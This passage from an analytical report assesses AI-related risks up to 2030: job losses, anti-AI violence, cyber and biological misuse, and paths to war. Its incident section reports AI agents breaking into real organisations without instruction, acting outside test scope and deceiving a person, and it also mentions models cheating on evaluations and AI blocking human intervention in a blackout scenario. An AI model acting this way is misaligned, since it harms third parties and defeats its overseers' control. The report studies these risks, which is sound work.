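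Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, which seems right. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some office occupations since about 2024, but nobody has established by how much.

### Studies that find little or nothing

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment from June to August 2026, by which time AI was common enough at work for an effect to show. The rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3%, according to Ekonomim's *Yapay zeka işe alımları vurdu mu?*, a Turkish report on the study. In earlier summers since 2022 it had ranged from 6.3% to 7.8%, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*.

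Fairlie and Wu used a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of AI from the business cycle. Suppose unemployment rises by 0.8 points among young graduates and 0.5 among older ones. A weak economy affects both groups, so only the remaining 0.3 points could be due to something specific to the young. Fairlie and Wu compared young graduates with older graduates and with young people who have no degree, and neither comparison showed a significant relative rise in young graduates' unemployment. Including people who want a job but have stopped looking added nearly two points to graduates' unemployment, but this broader measure did not rise significantly in 2026 either. When they compared occupations, they found some link with remote work.

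This method misses any harm that AI does equally to both groups. The data come from a monthly household survey that includes few people of any one age and occupation, so random variation could hide a moderate effect.

The result is also compatible with the payroll study's. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a care home is missing from the exposed occupations but isn't unemployed. In the payroll data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses. The care job may pay much less than programming, so the graduate can be seriously harmed even though unemployment doesn't rise.

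The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment rose over three years among young people both with and without degrees. Those without degrees are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI, so something else must be hurting young workers in general. AI could still be adding to the problem in particular occupations.

Researchers in Denmark can link surveys about AI to official records of what people earn. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024. They compared people and workplaces that had taken up chatbots with those that had not, before and after. The latest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), reports that most employers in these occupations had adopted chatbots and workers reported benefits, but earnings and recorded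 hours had not changed. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% after two years, and they hold for early-career jobs too.

Comparing users with non-users accounts for interest rates and recessions better than comparing occupations does, because both groups are exposed to them. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and if adopters were already growing faster, their growth could hide job losses. The comparison is also misleading if firms with chatbots take customers from firms without them, because AI then affects both groups. The surveys also predate AI systems that can carry out long tasks alone. Employers mostly used chatbots to reorganise work, adding tasks such as checking AI's output, according to a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. More capable systems may leave less of that work to do.

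Evidence from elsewhere is just as mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a German study that found no statistically significant link between AI and young people's employment after allowing for remote work and the country's recession. A study of 110 economies found that job advertisements fell in occupations exposed to AI, but no more for juniors than for senior staff.

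Rost and Stephany ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. Each manager imagined a lasting need for extra capacity. Some were told that the work was standardised, and others that it needed judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. The descriptions were assigned at random, so interest rates and remote work cannot explain the difference, but the managers only said what they would do. Asked separately, they expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, most of all for beginners but also for experienced staff. Rost and Stephany had instead predicted that demand for experienced staff would grow.

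### How many firms use AI

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes that the Census Bureau changed the AI question in its business survey in November 2025. Comparing the 3.7% of businesses that reported using AI in 2023 with a current figure therefore mixes real growth with the effect of the new wording. With the wording unchanged, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

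Surveys of workers show much higher adoption than surveys of firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that nearly half of American workers have adopted AI. Both figures can be right, because a bank with 50,000 employees and a café with five each count as one firm, and employees may use a chatbot without their firm having any policy on it. Neither figure measures job losses, and Denmark had high adoption with no detectable loss of hours. But if four firms in five still don't use AI, most of its effect on employment, good or bad, may not have happened yet.

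### Worry, protest and violence

Public opinion has changed faster than the employment figures. In a ZipRecruiter survey reported by KERA News, 47% of recent graduates said that AI had already affected hiring in their field. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. These beliefs matter for public order even if they are mistaken, because people can protest against losses they only expect, as they did over planned spending cuts in France and Italy in the 1990s.

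Most organised opposition to AI so far concerns data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. By March 2025 local opposition had blocked or delayed American projects worth $64 billion, according to the research project Data Center Watch. Residents object to noise, water use and electricity bills, and they mostly use planning hearings, lawsuits and elections. When a council refuses a permit, it costs the developer money, but it is also a sign that institutions are working, because angry residents can win without breaking the law.

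A few people have turned to violence. In April 2026 US prosecutors charged a Texas man over an alleged attack on an AI executive's home, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*. The Guardian reported that the man, aged 20, had allegedly tried to burn down the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the company's headquarters. The authorities found kerosene, a lighter and an anti-AI manifesto, according to AInauten's *‘A driver of political violence’*, which summarises the Guardian article. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*, also drawing on the Guardian, reports that someone fired shots through the home of a city councillor in Indianapolis and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

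It's not always clear which attacks count as violence against AI. A German group called Vulkangruppe sabotaged a Tesla factory, but out of opposition to Elon Musk, according to Tech Policy Press. Including it would inflate the trend. Journalists also look harder for such incidents once the subject is in the news, so reports may rise faster than attacks.

### Does AI create the conditions for political violence?

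Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, thinks the danger goes well beyond these incidents. In *Beyond Misuse*, Veilleux-Lepage (2026) argues that AI may also be changing the conditions from which political violence grows, and that research on AI and terrorism leaves out this important possibility. Such research usually focuses on how attackers or governments might use AI as a tool.

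Veilleux-Lepage builds on Mauro Lubrano's work on anti-technology extremism and describes three sources of grievance. AI changes who has work and wealth, shifts power within the state and other institutions, and disturbs personal and social life. A laid-off translator, an opponent of police surveillance and a parent whose child confides in a chatbot have little in common politically, but all three can blame AI. The speed of AI's adoption makes these grievances worse. Veilleux-Lepage told an event reported by The National (2026) that Americans had taken up cars, telephones and the internet far more slowly. He also told the Guardian that extremists hardly need their own ideologues, because technology executives' warnings about AI already serve the same purpose.

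Some evidence supports his view. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* attributes most earlier anti-technology violence to radical environmentalism, anarchism or eco-fascism, while experts at the event found recent attackers harder to classify. One would expect this if opposition to AI were becoming a cause of its own.

Widespread grievance is a poor guide to how many people will turn to violence. Half of American adults is about 130 million people. If a hundred of them committed attacks in one year, they would be fewer than one in a million. Conditions shared by all 130 million can't explain why those hundred acted and the rest did not, and they give little idea whether next year's number will be fifty or five thousand. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, carried out a violent campaign against industrial society from 1978 until his arrest in 1996. He killed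 three people and wrote a manifesto that millions could read, but no mass movement followed him.

Organised violence depends on people finding one another, and AI's effect on jobs has not yet brought them together. When a factory closes, hundreds of people in one town lose their wages on the same day. When a firm stops hiring, the people it would have hired are scattered, many find other work, and most never learn that the job would have existed. Mass lay-offs in a town that depends on call centres would be much closer to the conditions behind the Swing riots than anything in the current data.

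Veilleux-Lepage's argument is therefore more convincing as a warning about isolated attacks than as a forecast of mass disorder. These attacks can still do political damage, for instance by making councillors afraid to vote on a data centre, but a country can suffer many of them without approaching level 2.

### What a national crisis would look like in the data

For US unemployment to stay above 10% for a year before the end of 2030, it has to pass 10% by about the end of 2029. Starting from 4.1% in late 2026, it would have to rise by roughly one percentage point every six months for three years. It is not rising at anything like that rate now. But unemployment rose by five points in 22 months during the Great Recession, and at that speed a rise that began as late as autumn 2027 could still reach 10% in time. The lack of a sharp rise so far is therefore weaker evidence against this outcome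 than it seems, though it would be much more reassuring if it lasted until the end of 2027.

Job losses among the young workers in the payroll study could not cause a national crisis on their own. Workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed jobs made up about 4% of all employment in the sample. If all of them lost their jobs and none found other work, unemployment would rise from 4.1% to about 8%.

The losses would have to spread to older workers. Across all ages, the two most exposed groups of occupations contain 66% of the jobs in the sample. A 10% fall in those jobs would eliminate 6.6% of employment and raise unemployment to about 10.4%, again if nobody found other work or stopped looking. Over three years, that is a fall of about 3.5% a year. Exposed jobs held by the youngest workers are already shrinking at close to that rate, but highly exposed jobs across all ages grew by 0.1% in the year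 to July 2026. If they started shrinking by 3% a year and continued to do so, that would be a serious warning. The real threshold could be higher, because some people would find new jobs, or lower, because people who lost their wages would spend less, which would endanger other jobs.

Lay-offs would probably give an earlier signal. A firm that only stops hiring shrinks no faster than its staff retire or resign, so employment can't fall rapidly without dismissals. The national payroll data show no increase in departures from exposed jobs, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California that graduates in exposed occupations have had higher lay-off rates. If the same pattern appeared nationwide among workers in their thirties and forties, it would matter more than the gap for young workers widening by another few points.

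The rest of the economy would help show whether AI was the cause of job losses. In an ordinary recession, output falls and builders lose their jobs along with office staff. If AI were replacing workers, jobs exposed to AI would disappear while output kept growing. Labour force participation among people aged 25 to 54 would also be useful evidence, because few of them are retiring.

The threat to public order would be more worrying if the same groups attacked repeatedly, if violence followed lay-offs from one town to the next, or if police could no longer protect data centres and officials without the army. The number of angry people is a poor guide to that threat, and so is a single shocking attack. The reported attacks on AI targets described here killed nobody. But disorder can spread within months, as it did in 1830, so yearly counts would come too late to give much warning.

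## Infrastructure, cyberattack and biological misuse: tests and incidents

Weeks without power, payments, health care or communications would be a national crisis (level 2) even if AI caused no job losses. To cause one through a cyberattack, someone has to break into important computers, do damage that engineers can't quickly undo, and do it in many places at once. In tests, AI systems are very quickly getting better at breaking in. The best evidence on lasting damage comes from past outages, which had little or nothing to do with AI.

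### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has built a simulated company network named "The Last Ones". An AI system starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps to take over the network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

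Other models soon followed. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the test in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be luck. The average number of steps completed is more informative, and by July the best American models averaged 28.5 of the 32.

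The July figure comes from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), in which AISI and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed only 17 steps on average, but it finished once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. Moonshot planned to release it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model can refuse a dangerous request or cut off a customer, but nobody can recall a downloaded model. In 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, according to AISI, and the gap has since narrowed.

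Real networks are harder to attack than this one. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and a model pays no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also made sure that a route to the end exists. A rough calculation shows how much defenders could matter. Suppose a model finishes 60% of the time when nobody is watching, and defenders have a 5% chance of catching it at each of the 32 steps. Its chance of finishing is then

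0.60 × 0.95³² = 12%.

A criminal gang that doesn't care whom it robs could still try 20 such companies and have a 92% chance of taking over at least one. But someone who wants to black out a country has to succeed against particular companies, and probably several of them at about the same time.

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and that it is uncertain how the model would do against a well-defended one. AISI has been planning simulations with active defenders since the spring, but none of the posts it had listed by late October 2026 includes a result from one.

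Two other tests come closer to infrastructure or to real products. One is "Cooling Tower", AISI's second simulation. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs power stations and waterworks. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed this simulation too, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version failed, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial ones. Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower has no defenders.

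The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. The planted route in The Last Ones therefore can't fully explain the gains there, though models may still be unable to successfully attack the toughest targets.

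The pace is also hard to measure. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solve nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure how far above the trend they are. AISI has also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which could make some scores too high.

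### When agents reached real systems

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, also attacked real organisations several times in 2026, during tests that were supposed to be harmless. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to METR's investigation, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April. The Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems.

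AISI then had an incident in its own testing. It tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, it kept up potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person, who rejected the code it offered.

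AISI called the attempts unsuccessful and said it knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical report as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Willison's post gives the dates as 25 to 28 July. AISI contained the incident within about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. That hour presumably began when staff noticed the incident, so the agents seem to have gone unnoticed for much longer than it took to stop them.

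The number of agents, 700, is a poor measure of the damage, because a developer can start 700 copies of a program almost as easily as seven. The published accounts describe breached systems, wasted effort and suspended training, but no patients left without treatment or cities without power. By cost, these incidents appear to be far below level 1.

These incidents are more worrying as evidence about control. Nobody had told the agents to attack these organisations, so a country could suffer an AI-driven attack that nobody intended. The agents were also running at companies and an institute that monitor AI systems as part of their work. A small water company that gave a similar agent access to its computers would be less likely to notice an attack, though it would also be less likely to switch off the safety filters.

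### How earlier outages compare

Much larger failures have already happened without advanced AI:

| Event | Scale | Estimated cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Companies in more than 60 countries | $10 billion | Ten days for the shipping company Maersk to rebuild its computers, longer for some others |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the United States | About $3 billion for the company's owner | About a month for the main services, longer for others |
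| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies | Days for most computers, ten days for about 99% |

NotPetya was malicious software that Western governments blame on Russian military intelligence. It was aimed at Ukraine but spread to multinational companies that did business there. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Even so, its chairman said its shipping volume fell by only 20%, because staff handled bookings and containers manually.

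The CrowdStrike failure was an accident. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many of the machines one at a time, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. An error in an AI system with the same access to millions of computers could do as much damage as an attack.

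NotPetya's $10 billion in damage is a tenth of the financial threshold for a level 1 harm event, and none of the three failures caused a national crisis. Change Healthcare probably came closest, since an important part of American health care failed for weeks, but that part was mostly the payment system. Hospitals kept treating patients, and the company's owner lent them billions of dollars until payments resumed.

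Ordinary cybercrime is a poor guide here, because losses can double, as the LEAP panel expects, without interrupting any service.

### What makes a failure last

These cases suggest that the number of hacked computers matters less than how many services depend on the same supplier, whether equipment is physically damaged, how many people can do repairs, and whether anyone can do the work by hand.

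One failure at a shared supplier can disrupt thousands of organisations at once. CrowdStrike's customers included otherwise unconnected airlines, banks and hospitals, which all had to deal with the same problem on the same morning, each with its own emergency plan. AI agents may attack suppliers without anyone asking them to. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did this in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

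Physical damage takes longer to repair than damage to software. A company with clean backups can reinstall its programs in days, but a large electrical transformer can take two years or more to replace. The long outage in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria came from fallen lines and towers. To cause physical damage through a cyberattack, an attacker would need to make the equipment destroy itself, and engineers build in protective devices to prevent that.

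Forecasters consider even limited physical damage from a cyberattack unlikely. In late 2025, the consensus among RAND Forecasting Initiative forecasters was a 6% chance that a Russian government cyberattack would cause physical damage or casualties at energy or transport facilities in a NATO country within 18 months. The attack wouldn't have to involve AI, and damage to a single pump would count. At the same yearly rate, the chance over four years would be about 15%. Such an attack could still lead to something much worse if the victim retaliated with force.

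Repairs take longer when many organisations fail at once, because they have to share technicians and spare parts. Suppose a hospital group has 10,000 broken computers and 50 technicians, each of whom can restore 20 a day. The repairs would take 10 days. If ten such groups failed together and had to share the same 50 technicians, the repairs would take 100 days.

Staff who can operate equipment by hand can shorten an outage. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and switched the electricity back on by hand, and everyone had power again within about six hours. The same attack could have caused a longer outage on a more automated grid with fewer staff who knew the equipment. AI may weaken this fallback even without an attack, because a company that hands its scheduling or grid control to AI has less reason to keep people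 who can do the job themselves.

### The price of a three-month power shortage

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) put a price on a much longer failure in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report on AI systems that escape human control. They started from a RAND scenario in which AI systems that manage energy use cause longer and longer blackouts, then block people from intervening. They didn't estimate how likely this is. To estimate its cost, they assumed that:

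- the shortage lasts three months, in which the United States and the European Union would normally use about 1,640 million megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity;
- 5% to 15% of that demand goes unmet;
- each missing MWh costs customers $10,000 to $15,000. Economists call this the value of lost load, and it includes lost production, spoiled goods and inconvenience.

The total is the product of the three numbers:

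Low: 1,640 million × 5% × $10,000 = $0.82 trillion

High: 1,640 million × 15% × $15,000 = $3.69 trillion.

The midpoint is $2.26 trillion, more than 20 times the threshold for level 1. (The playbook misprints the low figure as $0.82 billion, but its midpoint uses the correct one.)

The high total exceeds the low one mainly because the share of demand triples, while the value of lost load rises by only half. But the assumed three-month duration matters more than either. Stix and colleagues kept it fixed, although it has the least support from experience. If the shortage lasted a week, the midpoint would fall to about $170 billion, and if it lasted a day, to $25 billion. The damage from an AI-driven blackout therefore depends mainly on how fast engineers can regain control and repair the grid.

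The value of lost load is also doubtful over three months, because it comes from outages of 8 to 16 hours, when people have had little time to adjust. In a longer shortage, factories would move their work to hours with power and shops would buy generators. The United States produces about $7,500 of output for every MWh it uses, so valuing lost electricity at $15,000 per MWh implies that losing 15% of it would cost as much as losing 30% of the country's output. South Africa rationed electricity on more than 300 days in 2023, yet its economy grew slightly.

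The result also depends on who loses electricity. If grid operators could rotate the cuts evenly, a 5% to 15% shortage would leave each customer without power for between one and four hours a day. This would be expensive and infuriating, but most essential services could continue. If the same shortage cut off all electricity to one region for three months, water pumps, hospitals and phone networks there would fail as their backup generators ran out of fuel. That would clearly be level 2, and the cost per MWh could be higher than Stix and colleagues assumed.

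### Can defenders keep up?

Defenders can use the same AI systems as attackers and have some advantages over them. They own the software, so they can search it openly for flaws, whereas an intruder has to hide. When a supplier fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update is protected. In 2026 AISI spent two weeks using leading models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. The search found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users, and staff fixed them.

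If this became routine, AI could make important systems safer. Companies could fix flaws unnoticed for decades, and new ones would be harder to find. Anthropic's restrictions on access to Mythos Preview were supposed to give defenders a head start, but Axios reports that this head start is disappearing faster than expected. The results for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 support that.

Customers are protected from a flaw only once they install the fix, and publishing the fix can show attackers where the flaw is. If attackers need 40 days to exploit the flaw and a hospital needs 30 days to install the fix, the hospital is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days and the hospital's to 20, the hospital is exposed for 15 days, even though it installs the fix faster. Hospitals and power companies often can't install updates quickly, because they have to test them first and can't just switch off a ward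 or a turbine.

AI will therefore probably help large technology companies more than small utilities and hospitals, which have old equipment and few security staff. That makes frequent local attacks more likely than a national collapse, unless attackers get through a large supplier's better defences and reach all its small customers at once. A single attack costing $10 billion or more by 2030 seems quite likely, since NotPetya cost that much without modern AI. An attack could cut off an essential service across a major economy for weeks only if repairs were also slow and the fallback failed. No AI test so far has measured either condition.

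### Can AI help a novice make a virus?

Biological misuse could kill far more people than a cyberattack. The fear is that AI gives untrained people the practical skills for it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. In the study, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

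The study randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. Models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because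 watching someone handle cells is better than reading about it.

This is the best public evidence on the question, but it can't rule out a substantial effect. One person accounts for the difference between the two groups' completion rates. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

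The result may also be out of date. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make fewer of the errors that held participants back. People are also getting better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of the cells might have shown what was going wrong. The trial also tested only novices, so it doesn't show how much AI can help trained biologists, who can spot bad answers and ask better questions.

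The trial was also easier than a real attack because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials secretly, and practised separate tasks without combining them into a whole project. A real attacker would also need a dangerous pathogen and a way to spread it. In late 2025 the consensus forecast at the RAND Forecasting Initiative was a 7% chance that human bioengineering would cause a major outbreak before 2030. That figure includes accidents and diseases of animals and crops, whether or not AI is involved, so the chance of an AI-assisted attack that starts a human pandemic should be well below 7%.

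Safeguards could lower the risk further, but they work less well on models that anyone can modify. In October 2026 AISI reported that excluding dangerous data when training open-weight protein models was effective, but that additional training might undo the effect.

A new trial with current models would show whether the risk to watch has changed, but it would have to be bigger than Hong and colleagues' trial or use tasks that more novices can finish. At the completion rates they saw, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

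## How AI could lead to war: theory, simulations and forecasts

A war between great powers would be an international crisis (level 3) by definition. Unlike a blackout or an epidemic, it can happen only if at least one government decides to fight, so an account of how AI could lead to war has to explain why one would.

### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

War kills people and destroys wealth on both sides, so both should prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it could expect to win by fighting. "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives several reasons why states sometimes fail to reach one, and two are most relevant here. First, each state knows more about its own strength than its rival does and has reasons to exaggerate it, so they may disagree about what settlement is fair. Second, when power is shifting, the rising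 state can't guarantee that it won't use its greater strength later.

An example shows how the second problem can cause a preventive war. Countries A and B dispute something worth 100 a year for ten years, or 1,000 in total. If they fight now, each has a 50% chance of winning everything, and the war costs each side 100. Each can therefore expect 500 − 100 = 400 from a war. An equal split gives each 500, so neither has a reason to fight.

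Now suppose that in a year A will have a technology that raises its chance of winning to 90%. The remaining nine years of benefits will be worth 900, so A could then expect 0.9 × 900 − 100 = 710 from a war and won't settle for less. That leaves B at most 190. Even if A gives B all of the first year's 100 to keep the peace, B gets at most 290. B can expect 400 from fighting now, so it attacks while the odds are even.

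Both would have been better off if A had promised B 450 over the ten years and kept 550 for itself. But B couldn't rely on that promise, because in a year A would be strong enough to break it. A smaller shift would not have caused a war. If A's chance of winning were going to rise only to 55%, B could expect at least 305 from fighting later. With the first year's 100, B would have at least 405, slightly more than it would get by attacking immediately.

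*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how AI could produce a large shift in power very quickly. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system that does first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed. If these copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The leading state might then acquire weapons its rival couldn't match, or even a way to find and destroy the rival's nuclear forces.

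The rival, B, would have to believe this in advance. If B expects a total of 190 if the shift happens and 550 if it doesn't (figures midway between what each side would accept), attacking is the better choice only if B thinks the shift is at least 42% likely.

AI makes such beliefs unreliable. A government can display its missiles without making them less effective, but if it demonstrates a new cyberweapon, its rival can fix the flaw that the weapon exploits. Governments therefore hide their best capabilities, and their rivals have to guess. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American guesses about China are based more on anxiety than on evidence. Chinese models have consistently performed worse than American ones in tests over the past year, yet many people in Washington still see China as catching up or about to win. A state that overestimates its rival in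 this way could attack to prevent a shift in power that would not have happened.

The damage from war is a much stronger deterrent between nuclear powers. If each side lost 600 by fighting, B could expect −100 from an attack and would do better to accept nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack took place. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. An open attack on the United States or China over AI would be far riskier.

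### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage takes far fewer resources than war, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of it could deter the great powers from seeking dominance through AI. A state that saw a rival trying to do so could secretly interfere with the rival's training runs, launch cyberattacks on its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. If every state expected this response, none would gain by trying. The researchers call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want states to tell one another how they would respond, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

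Nobody can see when an AI project becomes dangerous. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are used to answer customers' questions or to design the next AI system. A rival that waits for proof may therefore act too late, but acting on suspicion could destroy a harmless project and provoke a crisis.

Developers can also spread their computing over several sites. Suppose a saboteur has an 80% chance of disabling any one data centre, independently of the others. The chance of stopping a project falls from 80% if it has a single site to 33% (0.8⁵) if it has five and can continue with any one of them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable. The weaker state would again have to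 choose between a war and a shift in power.

Sabotage could also start the war that the threat of sabotage is meant to prevent. A threat deters only if the target knows who is making it, but covert sabotage works best when the target suspects nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that AI may make cyberattacks harder to trace, which raises the risk of escalation. If, during a crisis, American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory without orders, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, China could easily mistake the accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

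By 2030, secret interference with AI projects seems much more likely than open strikes, because states regularly hack one another without going to war. Such interference would damage relations and slow AI development, but it would not reach level 3 unless retaliation escalated.

### Taiwan and its chip factories

China has claimed Taiwan since long before modern AI, and has never ruled out taking it by force. But Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and AI companies in the United States and China depend on them.

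This dependence could make war less likely, because fighting would probably destroy the factories. It could also make war more likely. The more the United States restricts China's access to the best chips, the less China would lose if the factories were destroyed, while American companies would still lose most of their supply.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, considers whether a war over Taiwan would favour the United States or China and finds no clear answer. The United States would keep TSMC's factory in Arizona and whatever Intel could make, while China's own, less advanced factories would probably survive if nobody bombed them. The post cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of microprocessors would drop to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. China might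 not need to invade, since a blockade could be enough to make the United States relax its export controls.

The post's main argument is that a war may start for reasons that have little to do with AI. China is building landing barges and practising amphibious attacks, and its leaders may want to act before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country. Both sides would use AI in such a war, and the AI industry would suffer badly, but AI would not have caused it. AI would be a cause if, for example, Beijing attacked in 2029 to halt American AI development and would not have attacked otherwise.

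### AI in nuclear warning and command

AI could raise the risk of nuclear war by misleading the people who watch for an attack or by rushing those who decide how to respond. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, warns that AI may leave less time to respond and make failures harder to correct. That time is already short, since a long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China.

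Even a very accurate warning system gives mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose a system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, while the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million. In a million days it would give about 100 false alarms and one correct one, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alert as a false alarm, partly because he didn't trust the new system. An officer might find it harder to dismiss an alert from an AI system that had been right for years.

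AI could also make nuclear forces easier to find. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and submarines, which matter for deterrence because they are so hard to detect, might no longer be able to hide. They would probably still be safe in 2030, but a government that expected to lose this protection within ten years would face the same temptation as country B.

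In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from their talks mentions this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. A military could arguably comply by giving an officer two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation.

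Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He said that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. He added that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

### War games with language models and with people

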